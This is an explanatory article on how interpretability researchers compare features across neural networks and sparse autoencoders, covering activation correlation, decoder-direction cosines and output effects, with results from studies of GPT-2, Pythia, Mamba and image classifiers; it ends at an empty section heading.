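# Comparing learned features across neural networks: activation similarity, cosine similarity and output similarity

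## What a feature is and what it means to compare two

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets from data. Nobody decides in advance which properties of the input the trained network will detect. An image classifier may contain a quantity that rises when a curve or a dog's snout is in view, and a language model may contain one that rises on Korean text. Researchers call a property that a network represents in this way a feature. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, they try to find features and work out what each one does.

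Comparing features means asking whether a feature in one network is the same as a feature in another. Researchers use three kinds of measure. Activation similarity compares the inputs to which two features respond, cosine similarity compares the directions in which they point, and output similarity compares their effects on the network's output. These measures capture different kinds of similarity, and two features can score perfectly on one and zero on another. A claim that two networks share a feature therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

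Whether two networks share features matters because work on features is laborious. Researchers write explanations of features, remove or strengthen features to edit a network, and build monitors to detect them. Much of this work may carry over to another network if it has the same features. Otherwise, researchers have to start again, and a monitor reused without checking could miss what it was built to detect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an intervention that steers one model may fail on another.

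How much we should expect to carry over from one network to another depends on how similar the networks are. The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained independently on similar data develop similar features, connected in similar circuits. A circuit is a set of features or components and the connections through which they carry out some computation. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) raised the question early in *Convergent Learning*, and Olah, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made universality one of three claims they proposed as a basis for studying circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which networks share algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the internal representations themselves converge. They judge the strong form to be less well supported. *What, Where, and How* (2026) instead distinguishes which concepts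 networks represent from where they process them, since two networks may represent the same concepts but process them at different layers. Any test of the hypothesis on single features needs a measure of similarity, and the choice of measure can affect the result.

### Layers, neurons and directions

A network computes in layers. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, the next turns that list into another, and so on to the output. The numbers in a layer's list are its activations on that input, and a neuron is one position in the list. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) arrange a layer's activations in a matrix. For N inputs and a layer with D neurons, the matrix has N rows and D columns. Each row is the layer's representation of one input, and each column contains one neuron's activations on all the inputs. In a language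 model, the layer produces one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its context.

The D numbers in a row are also the coordinates of a point in a D-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. A direction is a vector of length one in this space, and the dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation extends along it. A neuron is the special case of a direction along one coordinate axis. Almost every other direction combines many neurons.

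Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on the architecture. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Rotating the axes before that step would change what the layer computes, so the axes are special there. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that such a layer has a privileged basis. Word embeddings, the vectors with which a language model represents its vocabulary, have no privileged basis. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights applied to the embeddings by the inverse of M, gives a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. The paper puts the residual stream in the same class. The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer of a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, adds its output, and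 much of the work on features in language models studies it.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

Some neurons stand for a single feature, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make poor units of comparison, because two networks could both represent Korean text cleanly without either having a neuron specifically for it.

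The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Only D directions can be exactly at right angles to one another in a D-dimensional space, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with D. A layer can therefore represent far more than D features, each with its own direction, but with some interference. When one feature is active, features whose directions overlap with it also appear slightly active. This does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

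*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue each have a direction, spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle. When only red is present, the dot product is 1 with the red direction and −½ with each of the others, and setting negative numbers to zero removes the two false readings. When red and green are present together, their sum has a dot product of ½ with each of them, so both register at half strength. The scheme works as long as colours rarely appear together. However the two axes are oriented, each neuron takes a non-zero value for at least two of the three colours.

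Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. It may be one cause of polysemanticity, but *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes the two. Barez and colleagues make the same point and add that neurons can become polysemantic even in a layer with enough neurons for all its features. Whatever causes polysemanticity, a method for comparing features has to be able to compare directions as well as neurons.

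The word "feature" still has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the last but admit that it is slightly circular. It also makes recurrence across networks part of the definition, although a comparison is supposed to test for that recurrence. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it. A weaker definition is enough for measurement, namely that a feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Researchers identify it by naming either a neuron, or a direction together with a rule for how strongly it is active.

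### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

Researchers often find such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate and very simple network that they train to rewrite the activations of one layer as a sum of learned directions, few of them active at once. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers used the method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, lightly adapted, an SAE consists of two equations:

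z = σ(W_enc h + b)

ĥ = W_dec z + b′

Here h is the layer's activation on one input, a vector of D numbers. The matrix W_enc has F rows, where F is usually several times D, and b holds one constant for each row. The function σ sets most of the resulting F numbers to zero and leaves none negative. The result is z, the list of latent activations. The second equation multiplies z by W_dec and adds a constant vector b′ to give ĥ, the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to keep ĥ close to h and z sparse. To make z sparse, it either penalises large activations or keeps only the k largest.

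The second equation expands to ĥ = b′ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F, where d_i is column i of W_dec. Each term belongs to one latent, the learned unit of an SAE. Latent i has an encoder vector, row i of W_enc, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation of the layer. It also has a decoder direction, d_i, which it adds to the reconstruction when active, and its own activation, z_i, on every input. Doubling d_i and halving z_i leaves the sum unchanged, so researchers conventionally scale decoder directions to length one. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, reserve "latent" for this learned component and "feature" for the property of the network that it may capture. This distinction matters because an SAE can reconstruct a layer well with latents that don't correspond to any particular feature.

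We can thus compare two latents by when they fire, which direction they have and how they affect the output. None of these determines the others. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for firing and direction. For example, suppose that a layer's activations all lie along a single direction, and that two SAEs each have two latents with that direction, one that fires on English inputs and one that fires on Korean inputs. The English latent of the first SAE and the Korean latent of the second have the same direction but never fire together. Now suppose that the activations always have the form (t, t), with t positive, and that both SAEs write them as t times (1, 0) plus t times (0, 1). The first latent of one SAE and the second latent of the other fire on the same inputs at the same strength, but their directions are perpendicular. A latent's effect on the output also depends on the later layers.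 If those layers cancel the part in which two directions differ, even perpendicular directions can have the same effect.

### Three questions, three measures

Activation similarity measures whether two features respond to the same inputs. To compute it, one runs a shared set of inputs through the network or networks, records how active each feature is on every input, and calculates how closely the two records agree, usually as a correlation.

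Cosine similarity measures how closely two features' directions align. It is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With SAEs, the vectors are normally the features' decoder directions. Comparing their encoder vectors instead may give a different result, because the encoder and decoder have separate weights.

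Output similarity measures whether the two features change the network's output in the same way. In a language model, a quick way to estimate a feature's effect on the output is to multiply its direction by the output matrix, the network's last matrix, which turns the final activation into one score for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the feature's logit weights, the amounts that its direction adds to each token's score, but it skips every layer in between. Ablation, which is slower, includes those layers by subtracting the feature's contribution (z_i d_i for a latent) from the layer's activation, running the rest of the network on what remains, and recording how the output changes.

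Which question matters most depends on what the match is for. A written explanation is usually based on the inputs that activate a feature most, and a monitor measures how active the feature is, so both uses depend mainly on whether the two features activate on the same inputs. Someone editing the network mainly needs to know whether the features affect its output in the same way.

### What two networks have in common

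A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run: the starting weights, the order of the data, or both. The network and the SAE trained on it each have their own seed, so "features differ across seeds" can mean that they differ between networks or between SAEs trained on the same network. If a researcher changes only the SAE's seed, the network stays the same, and any difference between the two sets of latents comes from the SAEs. Li (2026) points out in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that anyone who expects an edit to carry from one SAE to the other assumes that the feature belongs to the network and not to one training run of the SAE.

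The literature often conflates this case with two others in which the networks themselves differ. In one, the networks share an architecture but have different seeds. In the other, they differ in architecture or size.

| What differs | Activation similarity | Cosine similarity | Output similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the SAE (one network, one layer) | Defined | Defined | Defined |
| The network's seed | Defined | Computable, but meaningless without an alignment map | Defined |
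| The network's architecture or size | Defined once the inputs correspond | Undefined if widths differ; otherwise meaningless without an alignment map | Defined once the outputs correspond |

Two SAEs on the same layer share the inputs, the activation space and the later layers, which are all that the measures require. Two networks trained from different seeds share the inputs and the meaning of the outputs, but their coordinates are unrelated. Li, Yosinski and colleagues point out that reordering a layer's neurons, along with their connections, gives a network that computes the same function, so there is no reason for the fifth neuron of one network to correspond to the fifth of the other. A cosine between directions from the two networks is therefore meaningless until someone fits an alignment map, which is a rotation or other linear map from one activation space to the other. Outputs generally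 need no such map, as Klabunde and colleagues note for classifiers, because a given class is the same class for both networks.

When the architectures or sizes differ, the two layers may have different numbers of neurons, which leaves the cosine undefined. Activation similarity can still be computed as long as both networks can process the same inputs, but if two language models split a text into different tokens, one must align the tokens before correlating activations. Logit weights can be compared only over the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies.

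A mismatch is also harder to interpret when more things differ. Comparing two networks requires an SAE for each, so a latent without a counterpart may reflect a difference between the networks or only between their SAEs. A comparison of only two networks also cannot show whether the difference came from the training data, the course of training, the architecture or the starting weights, a limitation that *What, Where, and How* notes in its own design.

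In all three cases, the two sets of features have no shared numbering, because reordering the latents of an SAE or the neurons of a layer leaves its output unchanged. A comparison must therefore pair the features first. It can match each feature to its best match in the other set, in which case several features may share a match, or it can pair them one to one.

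## Activation similarity: whether two features respond to the same inputs

Activation similarity requires only that both networks accept the same inputs, so researchers have used it to compare networks with different seeds, architectures and sizes. They often also use it to choose a feature's match before they look at anything else.

### How to compute it

To compare feature A in one network with feature B in another, we first choose a set of inputs and run them all through both networks. Each observation is a single token in its context for a language model, or a single position in an image for an image network whose layers keep a spatial layout. Li and colleagues treated the convolutional layers of their image classifiers this way.

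The observations from the two networks then have to line up. They do so automatically for language models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For models with different tokenizers, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, divide the bytes of the text into spans at the boundaries both tokenizers share, then average each model's activations over the tokens in each span. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits "internationally" into "inter", "national" and "ly", and the other's splits it into "international" and "ly". The shared boundaries give two spans, "international" and "ly". A neuron in the first model with activation 2 on "inter" and 4 on "national" gets the value 3 on "international". When two image networks divide a picture into different grids, Dravid and colleagues interpolate the coarser grid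 to the size of the finer one.

This gives two lists of numbers, x₁ to x_N for feature A and y₁ to y_N for feature B, where x_t and y_t belong to the same piece of text or image. The usual score is the Pearson correlation:

r(A, B) = (1/N) Σ_t (x_t − μ_x)(y_t − μ_y) / (σ_x σ_y)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. The alternative is the cosine of the two lists:

cos(A, B) = Σ_t x_t y_t / (√(Σ_t x_t²) √(Σ_t y_t²))

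This cosine treats each list as a vector with N coordinates, one per observation. It differs from the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, which have one coordinate per neuron in the layer. The correlation is the same cosine after subtracting each list's mean from its entries.

Both scores ignore scale, so a feature whose activations run from 0 to 100 can match one whose activations run from 0 to 1. Only the correlation also ignores a constant offset. If two features vary independently, each with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0 but their cosine is 25/26, or about 0.96. For SAE latents the choice matters little, because they are at zero on most tokens and their means are close to zero. Neurons often have means well away from zero, so correlation is the safer score for them.

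Both formulas compare the two features' activations on the same inputs, so neither depends on the axes of either network. Rotating the second network's activation space and adjusting its weights to match changes every activation vector h to Rh, where R is the rotation, and changes the direction w that defines feature B to Rw. The dot product of Rh and Rw equals the dot product of h and w, so B's activations stay the same, and so does its score with A.

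To find a feature's match in another network, researchers compute its activation similarity with every feature there and keep the one with the highest score. The highest of several hundred thousand scores will be above zero even if the features are unrelated, so most of the studies below also measure a chance baseline.

Correlation measures only how close the relationship between two features' activations is to a straight line. Li and colleagues checked whether this mattered by repeating their matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one activation reduces uncertainty about the other, whatever the shape of the relationship. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. This is good evidence that correlation finds the clearest matches, but weaker evidence about pairs with middling scores.

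### Neurons in networks with different seeds

Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same architecture from different random starting weights. The classifiers' accuracies were all between 58.65% and 58.84%, so the differences inside them were not due to one having learned its task better. The researchers compared channels only within the same layer. A channel is a filter that the network applies at every position of the image. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of the channels in one network had no match in another with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3.

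When a unit has no match in the second network, that network may still detect the same thing by spreading the information over several units. To test this, Li and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicted each unit in one network from as few units as possible in the other. In the second layer, the map needed an average of 2.5 units and predicted almost as well as a map that could use every unit. In the first layer, it needed 4.7, and its prediction error was over a third higher than that of the unrestricted map (0.235 against 0.170). The maps for the later layers predicted poorly, for reasons that Li and colleagues did not understand. Those layers had the fewest matches, so it remains unclear whether their unmatched features were absent from the second network or just divided up differently.

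Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a similar test on language models. They took five copies of GPT-2, trained from different seeds, and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens. They also asked how much of each score depended on comparing neurons at all, as opposed to arbitrary directions in the same layer. For this baseline they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation, and looked for the best match among the resulting mixtures of neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two best scores, averaged over the other models:

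excess(i) = mean over models m of [ max_j r(i, j) − max_k r(i, k) ]

In this formula, j runs over the neurons of model m and k over the rotated mixtures. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in the small GPT-2.

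These shares can't be compared directly with the 83% of first-layer units that had a match in the image classifiers, because the two studies applied their thresholds to different quantities. Li and colleagues used the correlation itself, while Gurnee and colleagues first subtracted the baseline, so a neuron with a baseline score of 0.3 needed a correlation above 0.8. A neuron can fail this second test even though the other network contains the same information, if a random mixture of that network's neurons reproduces its activations nearly as well as any single neuron does.

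The neurons that did pass were mostly easy to interpret. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, another responds to medical text, and several each respond to a particular letter of the alphabet. They tend to be inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, as expected of neurons that each detect one thing. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a neuron's best score was, on average, only 0.049 higher in the most similar of the other four copies than in the least similar, so a neuron with a close match in one copy usually had a close match in all of them.

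A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), traced universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appear early and become more common during training, especially in the deeper layers, and over 80% remain universal at later stages. Removing them significantly raises the models' prediction error. This is a useful check because neurons that the network hardly uses could in principle still have correlated activations if they track the same thing in the text.

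### Latents in place of neurons

If many neurons respond to several unrelated things, we should expect low correlations between neurons even in networks that have learned the same features. The Anthropic researchers who decomposed a layer of 512 neurons tested this by training a second one-layer transformer from a different seed. They trained an SAE on each transformer, using different tokens for each, and compared the two sets of latents over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation between a latent in the first set and its best match in the second was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the two transformers' neurons.

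In one example, a latent in the first SAE and its best match in the second both respond to Arabic script. Their activations have a correlation of 0.91, although their logit weights agree much less closely. The closest neuron in the first transformer responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up only a small fraction of the text that activates it. Anyone who compared the two transformers neuron by neuron would have missed that both represent Arabic script. When a latent's best match is poor, the correlation alone cannot show whether the transformers differ or only their SAEs do.

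Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, separated these sources of disagreement more carefully. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The two models have the same tokenizer and training data. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. For each Pythia latent, they then found the highest correlation with any of the nearly 600,000 Mamba latents over one million tokens.

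The average of these best scores was 0.681. For comparison, Wang and colleagues found that the average was below 0.2 against a random SAE with as many latents and the same sparsity, 0.725 against another Pythia model with a different seed, and 0.806 against a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. The average between Pythia and Mamba was therefore only 0.044 lower than the average between two Pythia models. Changing only the SAEs' seed left the average 0.194 short of a perfect score of 1, which is more than half of the 0.319 shortfall between Pythia and Mamba.

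Neurons did much worse here as well. The correlation between each Pythia neuron and its best match in Mamba averaged 0.291, against a random baseline of 0.078.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other SAEs, other text and larger models:

| Set-up | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
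| Twice as many latents per SAE | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Twice the sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| SAEs that keep only the k largest activations | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Computer code as input | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The order of the three columns never changes, and the gap between the first two stays between about 0.03 and 0.06. The scores themselves vary much more. The same two models score 0.64 with one kind of SAE and 0.72 with another, so we learn little by comparing average correlations from studies that used different SAEs or different text. We learn much more from comparisons within one set-up.

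The average also depends on which model the search starts from. When Wang and colleagues started from Mamba's latents and looked for the best match in Pythia, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.74. They attribute this to Mamba having a larger share of simple latents, which are easier to match. Between Pythia and RWKV, a third architecture, the average was 0.61 starting from Pythia and 0.49 starting from RWKV.

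Simple latents tend to score much higher than abstract ones. Latents with correlations near 1 typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More abstract latents mostly score between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below about 0.2 usually make no sense to a human reader. Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern by having GPT-4o grade the latents for complexity, after checking its grades against those of human experts. Two latents that both respond to the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. A Pythia latent for kinds of intellectual works, such as treatises and biographies, had a correlation of only 0.36 with its best match, a Mamba latent for long words to do with books, videos and events. Whether these two are the same feature is a matter of judgement. Because abstract latents score low even when their themes agree, Wang and colleagues could not identify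 any feature that only one of the architectures has.

### Matching neurons in larger models

Most of these models are small by current standards. Dravid and colleagues later extended the comparison of neurons to language models with up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They studied Rosetta Neurons, pairs of neurons in two networks that are each other's best match. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Dravid and three colleagues, introduced the term and matched an image generator with other vision models on 1,600 generated images. It paired two units if each was among the other's five nearest neighbours. The newer work normally requires each to be the other's single nearest neighbour.

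The number of such pairs grows with model size, but more slowly than the number of neurons. It is proportional to the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of all neurons is about 40% of their share in the smaller model. The same rule fits comparisons among the GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, and separate comparisons among vision models.

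Two neurons can be each other's best match without being highly correlated, so these counts could include many weak pairs. Dravid and colleagues therefore ran two checks, and both produced very few pairs, with no steady growth. The first used untrained networks. The second used trained networks but shuffled one model's observations, so that the two lists no longer referred to the same text. Each neuron kept its overall distribution of activations, but only 20 to 100 pairs remained. The pairs in the main experiment must therefore depend on shared responses to particular inputs, though this doesn't show that every pair is a close match.

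Their explanation for the slow growth is that features compete for neurons. Suppose that the feature of rank r has importance w_r proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1, and let s_r stand for how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. Making a blurred feature clearer helps the network a lot, while making a clear one clearer still helps only a little. Dravid and colleagues express this as a network with N neurons maximising

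Σ_r w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ_r s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. In the solution, only features above a certain rank get any isolation, and that rank grows in proportion to N^(1/β). If two networks match on a neuron only where one feature dominates it, the number of matches grows at the same rate. Powers between 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. All the remaining features share neurons, in mixtures that differ from one network to the next.

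If this account is right, the matched neurons should also become more selective in larger models. They did in both language and vision models, by rough measures of selectivity. One family of vision models, DINOv3, doesn't follow the growth rule at all. Its training constrains the intermediate layers in a way its predecessor's did not, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged among the neurons.

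They also tested whether a matched neuron is useful as a detector. They used a single Rosetta Neuron from a Pythia model to pick out JavaScript functions from code in several languages. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Another neuron in the same layer, which also responds to JavaScript but isn't a Rosetta Neuron, scored 0.09. The comparison covers only one neuron of each kind.

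### What a middling correlation can mean

A correlation of 0.7 between two features' activations can arise in quite different ways, and in some of them the features are not the same, even though 0.7 sounds like a fairly close match.

Two features can have fairly high activation similarity even when one represents a narrower concept than the other. Suppose feature A responds to all French text and feature B only to French legal text. A is active on 1,000 tokens out of a million, B is active on 500 of those 1,000 and nowhere else, and each feature's activation is 1 whenever it is active. The cosine similarity of their activations is then 500 / (√1,000 × √500), or about 0.71. The correlation is almost the same, because both mean activations are close to zero. In general, if B is active on a fraction f of A's tokens and nowhere else, the score is about √f, so a feature that covers only a quarter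 of A's tokens still scores about 0.5.

Features A and B get a score of 0.71 if B is active on half of A's tokens and no others, but also if they are equally broad and share 71% of their tokens. To tell these cases apart, one can report both the share of A's tokens on which B is active and the share of B's tokens on which A is active. These are 50% and 100% in the first case, and both are 71% in the second.

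Differences in activation strength can also make correlation misleading. Suppose features A and B are active on exactly the same 1,000 tokens, but A has activation 3 on the first half and 1 on the second, while B has the reverse. Their correlation is about 0.6. Wang and colleagues suspect this pattern in abstract latents, where two latents share a theme but respond most strongly to different instances of it. Conversely, correlation can be high when two features share few tokens. Suppose both reach 10 on the same ten tokens, and each has activation 1 on 500 other tokens where the other is inactive. Each shares only 2% of its active tokens with the other, but their correlation is about 0.67 because the ten strong activations dominate the calculation.

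Recording only whether each feature is active would remove both problems, but it would give weak activations as much weight as strong ones, and weak activations are often less specific. When the Arabic latent in Anthropic's transformer is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5.

Another remedy is to compute the score only over tokens on which at least one of the features is active. This seems sensible for sparse features, since both are inactive on nearly all tokens and their agreement there is weak evidence that they are similar. The restriction doesn't change the cosine similarity, because tokens on which both activations are zero add nothing to its sums. But it changes the correlation a great deal, because the means are no longer near zero. Suppose two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, 500 of them shared, again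 always with activation 1. Their correlation is about 0.5 over a million tokens, but −0.5 over the 1,500 tokens on which at least one is active, because within this set each feature tends to be active where the other is not. In the earlier example of a broad and a narrow feature, the restricted correlation is undefined, because A is always 1 within the set and so has a standard deviation of zero.

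The Anthropic researchers used a variant of this idea to trace how the latents of a small SAE split into narrower ones in a larger SAE on the same transformer. They computed the cosine over the tokens on which one latent is active, then over the tokens on which the other is active, and kept the higher value. For the broad and narrow features above, the two values are 0.71 and 1, so the result is 1. This works for finding related latents, but not for testing whether two latents are the same, because a broad latent and a narrower one can get the maximum score.

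Similar features can also score low because they respond at slightly different tokens. Many Arabic characters take up two tokens, and the Anthropic researchers found one latent that responds to the last token of such a character and another that responds to the first. Both represent Arabic script, but they look nearly unrelated in a token-by-token correlation. Comparisons between architectures could have a similar problem, since Wang and colleagues found that Mamba often stores information about a token only when it reaches the next one. Averaging activations over whole words or sentences would make such features score as more similar, but averaging over sentences would also do this for features that respond to different words in the same sentence.

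### Features that are rarely active

If a feature is active once in every 100,000 tokens on average, a sample of 100,000 tokens is too small to score it reliably. There is a 37% chance that the feature is never active in the sample, in which case its standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined. If it is active once, any feature in the other network that happens to be active only on that token has a correlation of 1 with it. Among hundreds of thousands of candidates, there may well be such a feature.

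Using more tokens makes the measured overlap between rare features more reliable. A feature that activates on about one token in 100,000 would activate about ten times in the million tokens that Wang and colleagues used, about 410 times in the 41 million in Anthropic's comparison, and about 1,000 times in the 100 million that Gurnee and colleagues used. If the feature's true overlap with another feature is one half, the standard error of the estimate is 16 percentage points with ten activations and 2.5 with 410. Dravid and colleagues tried samples from a thousand to a hundred million tokens on one pair of models and found that the set of matched neurons became steadily more stable as the sample grew. They settled on ten million tokens as a compromise between stability and the computation required.

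These figures somewhat overstate the evidence because they treat every token as independent. A rare subject tends to come up many times in a few documents and not at all in the rest, so 400 activations may come from only a handful of texts. However large the sample, some features will also be too rare to compare well. A feature that is active once in ten million tokens needs a billion tokens to produce a hundred activations, and a monitor may need to detect even rarer features.

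Collecting only texts on which feature A is known to be active saves effort, but it leaves out most of the texts on which B is active and A is not. If B is much broader than A, it will then look like a good match. The sample therefore has to include texts selected for B as well, which means it no longer reflects how often either feature is active in ordinary text.

The variety of the data matters as much as its quantity. A latent for a programming language cannot get a meaningful score on a collection of novels, however large. Dravid and colleagues tested how much the choice of inputs affects their matches by comparing two vision models on real photographs and then on generated images. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated ones yielded about 93% as many matched neurons, and the overlap between the two sets (neurons in both divided by neurons in either) was about 0.8, so roughly 86 of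 every 100 matches found with photographs also appeared with generated images. The effect is fairly small for such a change in inputs, but a single dataset is still not enough to establish any one match.

### Properties that occur together

Two features can respond to the same inputs even though they detect different things, and more data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of a neuron in one network that detects cats' ears and a neuron in another that detects cats' tails. Pictures that contain one usually contain the other.

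In a set of 10,000 photographs, 900 might show a cat's ears, 800 a cat's tail and 750 both. If each neuron has activation 1 when its part of the cat is in view and 0 otherwise, their correlation is 0.87. A million photographs with the same proportions would give the same correlation, but it would be a more precise estimate.

Comparing activations position by position helps distinguish an ear feature from a tail feature, since ears and tails appear in different parts of a picture. It helps less with features that respond to a whole scene or document. In a language model, for example, a feature for French text and a feature for text about France may both be active throughout many of the same passages.

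Including inputs that separate the properties does help. If we add 500 photographs that show only the ears and 500 that show only the tail, the correlation between the two neurons falls from 0.87 to 0.49. English articles about France and French articles about chemistry would do the same for the two language features. But somebody has to suspect the confusion before they can collect the right inputs, and the final score depends on how many they add. With 2,000 extra photographs, the correlation would fall further, although neither neuron has changed.

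Jones describes a way to produce such inputs without knowing in advance which properties to separate. It starts with a picture of one thing, such as a toucan, and a target picture of another, such as a cat. An optimisation procedure changes the toucan picture until a chosen layer of one network responds to it as it does to the cat picture. If that network recognises cats only by their tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail. The procedure doesn't add ears, because ears would not bring the network's response closer to the target. The new picture activates the tail neuron but not the ear neuron in the other network, so it distinguishes the two.

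Jones and his colleagues applied this to nine image-classifier architectures. They measured the similarity of whole layers, using a score that combines the covariances between all the neurons in one network and all the neurons in the other. The average similarity was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on the altered pictures, which suggests that much of the apparent agreement came from properties that happen to occur together in photographs. Another possible explanation is that networks respond erratically to the altered pictures because such pictures are unlike anything in their training data. Networks trained to withstand small deliberate changes to their inputs scored as more similar to other networks. The method therefore doesn't give low scores to everything, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But the altered pictures may look more natural if they come from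 these networks.

The method is limited as a way to compare single features because it preserves everything that the chosen layer of the first network represents. If that layer represents both ears and tails, the altered picture will have both, and the two neurons will still be active together. The method is also harder to apply to language models because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly.

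Confusing the two properties is sometimes harmless. If a monitor will only be used on ordinary photographs of cats, a tail detector can replace an ear detector most of the time. It will fail when the cat is sitting on its tail, and a correlation computed on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how often that will matter on other images.

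## Cosine similarity between directions in one network

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two features. It needs no inputs, because the trained weights alone determine each direction. Activation similarity, by contrast, depends on which inputs are run through the network. Cosine similarity is well defined for two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network, and the experiments below compare such SAEs unless noted otherwise.

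### Cosines and their averages

For two decoder directions d and d′, the formula is

cos(d, d′) = d · d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. Decoder directions normally have length one, so the cosine is just their dot product. Two SAEs with F latents each give F² cosines, which researchers usually reduce to a single average.

Mean maximum cosine similarity takes each latent in the first SAE, finds its highest cosine with any latent in the second, and averages the results:

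MMCS = (1/F) Σ_i max_j cos(d_i, d′_j)

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace the measure to an early report by Sharkey and two co-authors (2022), who used it to compare learned directions with known true features and to compare SAEs of different sizes. Its weakness is that several latents can share one match. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore proposed a score that pairs the latents one to one, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient:

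PW-MCC = (1/F) max_π Σ_i |cos(d_i, d′_π(i))|

Here π ranges over all the ways to pair each latent in the first SAE with a distinct latent in the second. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying them all. The score doesn't use activations, despite the word "correlation" in its name.

Suppose each SAE has two latents. The first SAE's latents have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with latent 1 of the second SAE, but only 0.1 and 0.2 with latent 2. Mean maximum cosine similarity is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, because both latents can be matched to latent 1. The best one-to-one pairing averages only (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. The two scores seldom differ this much for real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the Hungarian algorithm matched most latents to the one with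 which they had the highest cosine similarity.

PW-MCC uses the absolute value of cosine similarity, so opposite directions count as a perfect match. This is questionable for SAEs whose activations are never negative, since latents with directions d and −d always push the reconstruction in opposite ways.

Any average also hides how agreement is distributed. An average of 0.8 could mean that 80% of the latents have an identical counterpart and the rest have no counterpart at all, or that every latent has a counterpart with a cosine of 0.8. Someone who wants to reuse the explanation of one latent needs to know which case applies.

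### Encoder vectors and decoder directions

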